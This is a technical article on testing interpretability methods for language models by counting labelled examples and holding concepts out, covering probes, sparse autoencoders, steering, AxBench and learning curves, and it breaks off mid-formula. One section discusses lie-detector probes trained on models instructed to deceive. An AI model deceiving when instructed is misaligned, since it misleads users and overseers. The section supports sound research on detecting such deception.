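# Label budgets and held-out concepts as tests of interpretability methods

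## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the two proposed tests

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network turns an input into an output. In language models, much of this work goes concept by concept. A researcher names a property of text, such as sarcasm or the mention of a bridge, and looks for something inside the model that tracks it. The researcher can then check the result by using it to detect the concept in new text or to make the model write about the concept. Methods that learn from labelled examples often do well on these checks, but it is hard to tell whether that is because they reveal something about the model or because learning from labelled examples generally works. Researchers have two kinds of test for telling these explanations apart. One limits the number of labelled examples, and the other requires researchers to settle every detail of the method before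 they learn which concepts it will be tested on.

### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). A concept is any property of text that a person can name. The running example is "the text mentions a bridge".

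A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes it as a classifier $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$, the activations of a language model $f$ at layer $l$ on input $x$, to a property $z$. The researcher trains $g$ on inputs labeled for $z$, without changing $f$.

To build a probe for bridges, a researcher might collect a hundred passages that mention a bridge and a hundred that do not, run the model on all of them and save the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, save only the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole passage. The researcher then uses logistic regression, a standard supervised method, to fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the activation $h$ comes from a bridge passage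 and low otherwise.

Difference-in-means is simpler still. It takes the average activation of the positive examples, subtracts the average activation of the negative ones, and uses the result as a direction:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two bridge passages have activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two other passages have activations (0, 4) and (2, 2), which average to (1, 3). The difference between the averages is (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. A new passage's detection score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. Here that is just the activation's first number, so a passage at (4, 7) scores 4 and one at (0, 7) scores 0.

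Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, include both methods in a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and steering concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. They score every token and then combine the token scores into one for the passage. (They describe taking the highest token score in one place and the average in another, so the exact rule is unclear.)

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require choosing a concept first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) bases its use of SAEs on two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both hold, it should be possible to recover all the directions at once without naming any of them.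 *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had used SAEs this way on a one-layer model, and the 2024 work applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

The SAE is a separate network with two layers. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Training minimises

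$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises every active unit, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Each unit $i$ is a latent (Templeton and others also call it a feature), $d_i$ is its direction, and the full set is the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average.

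Dictionaries can also be built from labelled examples. Wu and colleagues did this by fitting one direction per concept, which gave dictionaries of roughly 16,000 entries. They call the method supervised dictionary learning.

An SAE is trained without concept labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to. Usually a language model reads passages on which the latent fires strongly (takes a high value) and writes a short description. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is described as "Golden Gate Bridge" because its strongest activations are essentially all references to that bridge. It also responds, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments, and Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that it fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Another latent, from a smaller SAE, responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries,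 tunnels, bridges and even wormholes.

Neither the Golden Gate latent nor the transit latent simply detects mentions of a bridge. A village footbridge may barely activate the Golden Gate latent, and a ferry timetable may well activate the transit one. Descriptions based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly can also make it seem more specific than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, points out that most of the time the Golden Gate latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

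A researcher who wants a bridge detector from an SAE can either trust the descriptions and take the latent whose description fits best, or use labelled examples to choose. Kantamneni and colleagues use labelled examples. They run the SAE on the labelled passages, keep the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between positives and negatives, and fit a logistic regression on those alone. This method uses labels, so the next section sets out how to count them.

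Probes and latents also have different purposes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper that uses both, describes the aim of a probe as predicting a concept as accurately as possible, and the aim of an SAE as isolating information in pieces that people can identify and test one by one. A latent might therefore be less accurate than a probe and still be useful.

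### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. Usually, the researcher picks a direction $w$ and a strength $\alpha$ and replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$. The direction $w$, called a steering vector, can be a difference-in-means direction, the weights of a probe or the decoder direction $d_i$ of a latent. Wu and colleagues trace the difference-in-means version to 2016 work on image generators. With a good steering vector for bridges, a model asked for a pasta recipe should still give the recipe but mention a bridge in it.

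Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which detection leaves open. Researchers train a probe after the model is finished, and Belinkov stresses that the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If adding a direction makes the model write about bridges, the direction has at least some causal effect on the model's output.

### AUROC and the steering score

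AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a bridge probe gives three bridge passages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other passages 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bridge passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

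AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing a probe's probability with the raw value of a latent. However, it does not reflect how rare a concept is. In the example, a cut-off low enough to catch all three bridge passages also catches one of the three others. If one passage in a hundred mentioned a bridge, the same detector would raise about 33 false alarms for each true hit, and its AUROC would still be 0.89. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second measurement on data where only about 1 per cent of the examples are positive.

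For steering, they have a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept is present, whether the response relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

and it is zero if any rating is zero. One response that they print, to a request to explain natural selection, got ratings of 1, 2 and 2. The ordinary average is 1.67 and the harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Another got 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. Its ordinary average is a respectable 1, but its steering score is 0.

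The harmonic mean is computed from reciprocals, and small numbers have large reciprocals, so the lowest rating has the most influence on the score. This makes it suitable for a steering test. A model that ignores the steering and answers the question perfectly would get ratings of 0, 2 and 2, as would a fluent essay on bridges that never addresses the question. The arithmetic mean of those ratings is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. Because each rating is 0, 1 or 2, a single response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A reported average of 0.5 over many responses therefore means that at least half of them got a 0 on at least one rating.

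Wu and colleagues used separate ratings because, when they put everything into one question, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added a fluency rating because a model can otherwise score points with incoherent fragments that touch on the concept and the instruction.

### What a high score may show

Suppose a bridge probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on passages it wasn't trained on. Memorising the training examples can't explain that score. But the test still uses the concept the probe was trained to detect, and the score may depend on the information in the activations, the labels, and the classifier's ability to learn from them.

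In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of grammar probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue that as long as the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Activations do preserve much of the text, so a classifier trained on plenty of bridge examples could score very well by reacting to "bridge", "viaduct" and "span", whether or not the model organises anything around bridges.

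Their own safeguard was the control task. They gave every word a random label, the same one each time the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A probe with 95 per cent on real labels and 90 per cent on random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, and memory alone might account for most of its success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still teaches the idea, and *Excess Separability* (2026) takes it as settled that probe accuracy means something only relative to a declared control. The control task suits individual words best, however, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences, such as "mentions a bridge".

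A control task checks a probe against noise, but for SAEs and other interpretability methods the more important question is whether they beat plain supervised learning on the same activations, and if so why. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody has ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check the latents against it. They propose practical tasks with strong baselines as the next best thing. But if the interpretability method also learns from labels, a win on a practical task again leaves open whether the method found the concept in the activations or learned it from the labels.

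### Fewer labels, or unseen concepts

The label-budget test measures sample efficiency, or how few labelled examples a method needs to reach a given performance. Hewitt and Liang tried something similar on their probes, cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, expecting that a general rule would take fewer examples to learn than a memorised list. The current version usually produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labels. If the SAE has already learned a bridge latent, a few labelled passages should be enough to identify it, whereas logistic regression has to learn its direction from the labels.

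Kantamneni and colleagues give the theoretical reason to expect this. They hypothesised that a set of interpretable latents should provide "a useful inductive bias" where probing is hard, and picked four conditions that make it so: few examples, very unequal numbers of positives and negatives, deliberate errors in the labels, and test texts of a different kind from the training texts.

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another when the data allow both. In a space with thousands of dimensions, countless directions separate two passages about bridges from two other passages, and many of them track accidents, such as both bridge passages being travel writing. Logistic regression with the usual penalty picks the direction that separates the passages with small weights, whatever that direction means. A learner restricted to sparse autoencoder latents has fewer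 options, and if those latents correspond to concepts people have words for, it is more likely to pick one about bridges. With a thousand examples, the data rule out most of the accidental directions and the learner's bias matters little, so the methods are best compared under hard conditions, such as having few labels.

The argument depends on the dictionary having a suitable latent. A dictionary with a million entries will also contain latents that fire on two given bridge passages for unrelated reasons, and four labels are too few to rule those out. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's "true" representations might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing, so a method could fail this test even if its latents are real.

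The other remedy tests for generality. The researcher fixes the method's training, settings and selection rules, and only then learns which concepts the test will use. A bridge probe can't be trained without bridge labels, so for probes the researcher can fix only the training recipe in advance. Other systems need no refitting for a new concept. Wu and colleagues built one by fitting directions to thousands of concepts with labelled examples, then fine-tuning a language model to turn a written description of a concept into its direction. They kept the 500 test concepts out of that training. Given the words "mentions of a bridge", such a system should return a usable direction even if it was never trained on a labelled bridge passage. A later section discusses several possible answers to how strictly a concept must be held out to count as unseen.

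Needing few labels and generalising to held-out concepts are separate properties. A well-regularised probe might need only ten labels per concept and still have to be trained from scratch for each new one. The description-to-direction system needs no labels for a new concept, but its training used more than a million labelled examples of other concepts.

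## What counts as a label

A label is an answer to the question of whether a given text has a given concept. When someone reads a passage and records that it mentions a bridge, that is one label for the bridge concept. The answer can come from a person, a language model or a rule, and it can be a yes or no or a rating from 0 to 2. The label budget is the total number of labelled examples that a method may use for one concept $c$, for any purpose:

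$$B(c) = |L_{\text{fit}} \cup L_{\text{settings}} \cup L_{\text{latent}} \cup L_{\text{threshold}} \cup L_{\text{strength}} \cup L_{\text{name}}|$$

Each $L$ is the set of examples whose labels for $c$ were used for one decision: fitting the weights, choosing settings such as the size of a penalty, picking a latent, setting the cut-off above which a score counts as a detection, choosing the steering strength, or naming a feature. The formula takes the union of these sets, so an example counts once even if its label was used for several decisions.

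Suppose a researcher fits a bridge probe on 20 labelled passages, compares five penalties on 30 others and sets the cut-off on 10 more. The budget is 60, although a paper might call this a 20-label probe. If she had chosen the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the 20 and checking on the rest, and had set the cut-off on the same 20, the budget would be 20. Labels used for selection count even when nothing is fitted, so someone who tries three bridge latents on 40 labelled passages and keeps the best one has used 40 labels. Test labels are excluded from the budget only if they are used solely to compute the final score.

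### Activations, computing and descriptions

Training an SAE takes no concept labels, so it adds nothing to the label budget as long as the choice of texts doesn't depend on the concept. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), one of the methods in AxBench, pairs activations at random and finds the main direction along which the pairs differ, without using labels. But Wu and colleagues ran it on a pool in which half of the passages had the concept, and putting together such a pool takes labels.

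Computation is also separate from labels. For example, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) defines an output score, which compares the words that a latent's direction points to with the latent's effect on the model's output. Computing this score requires running the model many times, but it requires no judgement about whether any text mentions a bridge.

A written description, such as "mentions of a bridge", takes one sentence to write and may help a method more than a handful of labels. It makes clear which concept is meant, which a few labelled passages can leave unclear. A method given the description has therefore had help, even if its label budget is zero. A fair account lists the description next to the labels, since a competing method could use it too.

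### Why tuning counts

Labels used for tuning are the easiest to leave out of the count, and two earlier fields went wrong by doing so. One was semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Picking SAE latents with labels is similar, because the dictionary is learned from unlabelled activations and the labels are used afterwards. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out that many papers on SVHN, a set of digit photographs, trained on 1,000 labels and then tuned on a validation set of about 7,000, although anyone with 8,000 labels would have trained on most of them.

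They also reran the comparison with 1,000 tuning trials for every method, including the baseline that ignored the unlabelled data. Earlier authors had reported that one method, the Π-model, cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85 to 12.36 per cent with 4,000 labels. In the rerun, the error went from 20.26 to 16.37 per cent, so a gain of 22 points became a gain of 4. Most of the difference came from the baseline, which was almost 15 points better than the earlier authors had reported. (The rerun used a different network, so tuning may not explain all of it.)

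Shrinking the validation set to a realistic size creates another problem. Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over $n$ independent examples is likely to stray from the true value:

$$P(|\bar{V} - E[V]| < p) > 1 - 2e^{-2np^2}$$

By this bound, estimating an error rate to within one point with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples. With $n = 144$, the margin is about 11 points. The bound is cautious, but a direct test also failed to distinguish the methods when the validation set was a tenth the size of the 1,000-label training set. Somebody with 100 labels for a concept can't use a fraction of them to choose reliably between two good probes.

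Unlabelled data may still be useful. In the 2018 study, transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on another labelled dataset, beat every semi-supervised method. But *RealMix* (2019) reported that its own method and a rival, MixMatch, both beat transfer learning.

Researchers studying few-shot learning with language models repeated the mistake. They claimed that a model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but they had usually used many held-out examples to choose the prompt's wording, which matters a great deal. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used only five examples per task and chose among a dozen or so prompts by cross-validation on those five. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with prompts chosen on held-out data. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat a randomly chosen one only about 56 per cent of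 the time.

In their second experiment, they took ADAPET, then the best few-shot method on a standard suite of language tasks, and chose two of its settings using only the 32 training examples. Its average score fell from about 77 to 73, below two older methods it was supposed to have replaced. They used published scores for the older methods, so the ranking might change again if someone retuned those methods using only the training examples.

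From this, Perez and colleagues concluded that validation examples count as labels, as in the formula above, and that they include every example used to decide on any aspect of learning. A method with 16 training labels and 1,000 validation labels should therefore be compared with a supervised baseline trained on 1,016. Perez and colleagues also found that CLIP, an image model with a reputation for needing no labelled examples, owed some of its accuracy on ImageNet to prompts that its developers had tuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers put the gain from tuning prompts at 5 per cent. A steering method that works "from the description alone" needs the same check, because somebody may have adjusted how it uses descriptions to improve its results on the test concepts.

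### The accounts of AxBench

AxBench covers four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each site, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. They produced 144 training examples per concept, half positive and half negative, plus about 72 for testing detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by answering ordinary instructions while working in the concept. The negatives, which all concepts share, are the Gemma model's own answers to random instructions. Each site has 36,216 training texts, which fits 72 positives for each of the 500 concepts and a common pool of 216 negatives.

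A fitted method still uses 144 labelled texts for each concept, so all 144 should count towards its label budget. However, nobody checked the negatives against each concept. They are treated as negatives because an ordinary answer to a random question is unlikely to mention, say, a bridge. The test set adds harder cases, in which a related word appears in another sense, such as "bridge" in a text on dentistry.

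The table gives the average scores over the four sites, with the labels that each method used.

| Method | Labelled examples per concept | Detection (AUROC) | Judged responses for choosing strength | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a description | 0 | 0.929 | 0 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent taken by its description | 0 | 0.695 | 70 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 144 | 0.917 | 70 | 0.157 |
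| Difference-in-means | 144 | 0.942 | 70 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 144, plus tuning | 0.940 | 70 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction fitted to detect and steer) | 144, plus tuning | 0.938 | 70 | 0.543 |
| Bag of words (word counts, no activations) | 144, plus tuning | 0.914 | – | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 72 positives, plus tuning | 0.912 | 70 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 144 texts, labels unread | 0.712 | 70 | 0.127 |
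| Main axis of variation (PCA) | 72 positives | 0.652 | 70 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 72 positives, plus tuning | – | 0 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 72 positives, plus tuning | – | 0 | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 72 positives, plus tuning | – | 0 | 0.615 |

The two SAE rows show what labels contribute to detection. The first SAE method needs no labels and has a mean AUROC of 0.695. The set-up favors this method because the concepts came from the SAE's own list of descriptions, so nobody had to search for a matching latent. For the second method, Wu and colleagues scored the latents on the 144 training examples and kept the one with the highest AUROC, which averages 0.917 on the test examples. So the dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the description was attached to a different latent. Wu and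 colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

However, the improvement of 0.222 came from labels. When both methods have the same 144 labels, difference-in-means scores 0.025 higher than the SAE. Bag of words, which doesn't use the model's internals, scores within 0.003 of the label-chosen latent. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1. As a detector, the SAE needs fewer labels than these methods only when it uses none, and then it does much worse.

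Labels did not improve steering. The latent chosen with labels scored 0.157, against 0.165 for the one chosen by its description, and it won slightly fewer than half of the direct comparisons. The labels tested only how well a latent detects the concept, and a latent that detects a concept may not affect what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* supports this explanation. In its experiments, latents with high output scores steered much better, while those whose activations only matched their associated words were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

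Every method that adds a direction to the activations also used labels to set the steering strength, including the SAE that had used none for detection. Wu and colleagues generated responses at 14 strengths on 10 instructions for each concept, using five instructions to pick the strength and the other five to measure the score. Picking the strength therefore took $14 \times 5 = 70$ responses per concept, each with three ratings from a language model, or 210 ratings per concept. One of the three ratings gives the same information as a label, so these responses belong in the budget. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, and some methods avoid these ratings by using one fixed strength for all concepts.

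Choosing a steering strength from seventy responses is also noisy. The lowest steering score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six scored above zero. With five instructions per strength, even the strength that looked best had fewer than one such response on average. Many of the choices must have rested on one or two lucky responses. This may have lowered the SAEs' scores, although difference-in-means faced the same noise and scored higher.

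Other steps use fewer labels. Wu and colleagues used ten concepts to tune the methods that need training, with 936 training texts and about 760 test texts per site. Spread over 500 concepts, that is three to four examples each, but the ten concepts overlap with the 500, so a few of the test concepts had already influenced the settings. Difference-in-means needed no tuning. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of positives found). Unlike AUROC, it needs a cut-off, and Wu and colleagues used labels to pick the one that maximised it.

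Leaving concepts out can also raise a steering average. *From Input to Output* (2026) does this with 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, where unfiltered SAE steering scored 0.140. A language model was given interpretations of what activates each latent and what it does to the output, and judged which latents were likely to steer. The resulting filter kept varying shares of the concepts and beat the unfiltered baseline by 23.2 per cent, averaged over those shares. It needs no new concept labels, but the higher score applies only to the concepts it kept.

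### Labels that name many features at once

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded to AxBench by arguing that SAEs had done badly because their latents were poorly named. They produced better names using labels, which were the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. For each post, they computed the share of words or word pieces on which a latent fires, and counted the latent as detecting a tag, such as "baseball", when that share passed a cut-off. They compared every latent with every tag on a site, trying 19 cut-offs for each pair, and scored the agreement with a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is.

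They then kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, and from these took the 50 best pairs. They did this for 11 sites, from cooking to physics, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents at two layers of the larger Gemma model. To evaluate steering, they fixed each remaining latent at 20 strengths on 20 instructions and had a language model judge the responses as in AxBench.

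On several of the sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored around 0.6 on that model. Jørgensen and Hansen call this "close to on par" with LoRA and acknowledge that it falls short of prompting. They give the scores only as plots, so an exact comparison isn't possible. When they steered with 100 random latents under their original published names, they got roughly the weak results that Wu and colleagues had reported, so their method had found better pairs of latent and name. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. They couldn't steer a Llama model well with the SAEs available for it.

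Whether this is a win for SAEs depends on what the competitors would have done with the same resources. The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The concepts are the tags that best matched a latent, whereas LoRA's score is for the 500 AxBench concepts. Prompting also improved on the tags, which suggests that they are easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating alone mostly closed, which easier concepts would not explain by themselves.
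- They chose the strength for each pair by cross-validation in four parts, so each choice drew on 15 instructions at 20 strengths, or 300 judged responses, against 70 in AxBench. They say that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for every concept.
- They took the scores for the supervised methods from AxBench. Nobody fitted difference-in-means or LoRA to the tagged posts.

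The labels can be counted in two ways. Suppose a site has 10,000 tagged posts and the procedure names 50 latents. Dividing the posts equally gives 200 per name, which is a sensible measure of the work of building a catalogue. But to assign the name "baseball", the procedure used 10,000 yes-or-no answers about baseball, at least 50 of them yes, and a baseball probe could have trained on the same answers. A test of whether the SAE needs fewer labels than a probe should count all 10,000, because that measures how much the method could learn about the concept.

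Once the baseball latent has been identified, anyone can reuse it without new labels, but a stored direction from any other method is just as reusable. Wu and colleagues released their supervised dictionaries, so later users can look up concepts in those without new labels too. Reuse would favour the SAE if its names extended to concepts that nobody had tagged. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test that, because every concept they steered with was a tag they had used to help choose its latent.

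The tags are also imperfect labels. Someone who mentions Europe in a question about doctoral applications may not tag the post "europe", so a latent that correctly fires on Europe looks wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their agreement score to favour latents that fire on much of a post, partly to get around this. They tuned it on one layer and seven sites and left out the other layer and four sites, so at least part of their result doesn't depend on the tuning choices. The tuning used further judged responses, which a complete budget would include.

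### Labels written by a language model

Wu and colleagues report that generating AxBench's 144 examples per concept costs about $0.008. At that price, 500 concepts cost $4 and 16,000 cost $128, and a method that needs four labeled examples instead of 144 saves less than a cent per concept.

Both methods started from the same one-sentence description of a concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts to match the description, and difference-in-means learned from those texts, while the SAE method used the description to find the latent for the concept. With the same human effort, difference-in-means reached 0.942 and the SAE method reached 0.695, but difference-in-means also used 144 labels that the SAE method did not need. A report should therefore count generated labels as labels and note separately who wrote them and what they cost. Leaving them out because they were cheap would hide the fact that difference-in-means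 learned its direction from examples.

A classifier trained on generated labels can also learn something other than the concept. In AxBench's training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives, so a classifier could do fairly well by telling the two writers apart. Wu and colleagues say that their bag-of-words baseline exploits statistical biases in model-generated text, and its score of 0.914 suggests that surface cues provide much of the signal. The hard negatives in the test set, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, limit this shortcut but may not remove it. Testing on a few hundred passages that people found in ordinary text and labelled by hand would show how much of the 0.942 score remains without it.

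When a language model can both write about and recognise a concept, such as bridges, the realistic comparison for an SAE is a probe trained on as many generated labels as it can use. The probe may not need many, since Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1's scores level off beyond a certain number of examples. Capping the probe at ten labels is still a useful test of inductive bias, but practitioners are no longer likely to face that limit for such concepts.

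### When labels are scarce

Labels are scarce when no cheap judge can supply them. In some fields, only experts can judge the text. In others, the text doesn't contain the answer, and lying is the clearest example. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors for four open-weight models on a dataset called Liars' Bench, where a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. A language model that reads only the reply cannot supply this label, because a lie and an honest mistake can be identical. Someone has to know the truth and check how the same model answers under normal conditions.

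Labels of this kind also don't transfer between models, since one model may know a fact that another gets wrong. The audit needed a separate probe for each model, and it lacked some of the data needed to test whether the probes worked on other types of lie. Llama had examples of all three additional types, Mistral and Qwen had examples of two each, and Gemma had examples of only one.

Researchers often deal with the shortage by using a label that is easier to obtain. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. The data for one probe came from telling a model to be either honest or deceptive, asking it where certain cities are, and then asking "Did you lie?" This procedure can easily produce thousands of examples, but it controls only the instruction the model receives.

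*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests what probes learn from labels that record the instruction. In one control, the researchers inserted responses that stated no value and so could not be lies, and the probes still separated the honest from the deceptive instructions. A high AUROC on such labels therefore doesn't by itself show that a probe detects lying.

A label counts towards the budget of the concept it labels. A probe trained on 10,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model was told to lie, and then adjusted on 20 verified lies, has a budget of 20 for lying and 10,000 for the separate concept of having been told to lie. A sparse autoencoder that could find a latent for lying from the same 20 examples would save labels that are expensive to replace.

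## Plotting performance against the number of labels

The better of two methods at 10 labels may be the worse one at 1,000, so a comparison at a single budget can mislead. Researchers therefore run each method at several budgets and plot its learning curve over the number of labels, $n$. (Engineers also use "learning curve" for progress during one training run, which is a different plot.)

### Building the curve

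Suppose a researcher has 1,500 passages labelled for bridges and wants to compare difference-in-means with a logistic regression probe. She sets aside 500 as a test set. From the other 1,000 she draws 2, trains both methods on them and scores both on the test set. She then repeats this with 4 labels, 8, 16 and so on up to 512. Kantamneni and colleagues used 20 budgets from 2 to 1,024, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Two extra labels matter far more at a budget of 2 than at 1,000, so this spacing concentrates the measurements at small budgets, where performance changes fastest.

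One draw of labels gives one individual curve, which may owe a lot to luck. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the subject, define the learning curve proper as an average over all the training sets of size $n$ that the researcher might have drawn:

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right].$$

Here $S_n$ is a training set of $n$ examples, $A(S_n)$ is the classifier that method $A$ learns from it, and $R$ is that classifier's expected loss on new data. Researchers cannot average over every possible training set, so they repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and average the results. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for standard classifiers, used 25 repeats per curve.

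A researcher can nest the label sets or resample them. In a nested design, each set contains all the smaller ones, as when someone keeps labelling. Each individual curve is then fairly smooth, but an odd passage among the first two stays in every later set. With resampling, she draws a fresh set at each budget, which makes individual curves more jagged. Averaged over enough seeds, both designs estimate the same curve. In either design, sets drawn with different seeds overlap substantially once $n$ is a large part of the pool. Two random sets of 512 from a pool of 1,000 share about half their passages, so the spread between seeds understates the real uncertainty at large budgets. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) avoided the overlap in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* by splitting the training data into separate parts, for example by training four classifiers on a quarter each.

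A small random sample can miss one of the classes. If half the pool is positive, four randomly drawn examples all come from the same class about one time in eight, and such a sample can't show how the classes differ. Drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives prevents this.

With a fixed test set, any movement along the curve comes from the training labels. Viering and Loog describe testing instead on whatever the training draw leaves over, which wastes no examples but makes the test set change with $n$. However, the quirks of a fixed test set affect every point on the plot. Kantamneni and colleagues used test sets that averaged 1,945 examples, but the smallest had only 100. At that size, a measured accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and new training seeds don't reduce it.

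A method's settings must also be chosen using only the labels in the budget. The best penalty for a probe changes with $n$, since a probe with four labels usually needs a stronger penalty than one with a thousand. Viering and Loog point out that tuning only once makes curves worse than necessary, and recommend tuning by cross-validation on each training set. This is impossible at $n = 2$, because holding out one label leaves a training set with only one class. The researcher then needs a default chosen beforehand, perhaps on other concepts.

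Preprocessing can leak information too. An earlier version of the database that Yan and colleagues rebuilt filled in missing values using the whole dataset, including test examples. They published versions with and without this leak, and consider the leak acceptable for someone who already has all the data and wants to pick a model quickly, but not for someone estimating how much data a task needs. Centring activations on the average of a labelled pool is a similar mistake, though it appears to use no labels. If half the pool is positive, that average lies midway between the two class averages, a point that is hard to locate from two labels.

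### Four measurements on one plot

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, set out a common framework for summarising such curves in order to compare representations, which are different ways of encoding the same inputs. For example, a language model's raw activations and the latents of a sparse autoencoder are two representations of the same text. For each representation, they train a probe on $n$ examples and plot its loss against $n$, which they call the loss-data curve. The loss for one example is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. (Whitney and colleagues use natural logarithms, which only changes the units.) A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 0.1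 has a loss of 3.3 bits. $L(n)$ is the average loss on new examples after training on $n$ labels, averaged over draws of the labels.

The simplest measure is the loss at a chosen $n$, the height of the curve at that point:

$$m_{\text{loss}}(n) = L(n).$$

Most benchmark tables report performance at a fixed number of labels $n$, usually as accuracy or AUROC. Whitney and colleagues interpret estimates of the mutual information between a representation and the labels as measuring the loss that remains as $n$ goes to infinity.

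Minimum description length adds up the loss along the way:

$$m_{\text{MDL}}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i).$$

It is the area under the loss-data curve up to $n$. The principle goes back to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen in 1978. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied it to probes by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree on a learning algorithm and a random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels with no compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. With blocks ending at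 $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

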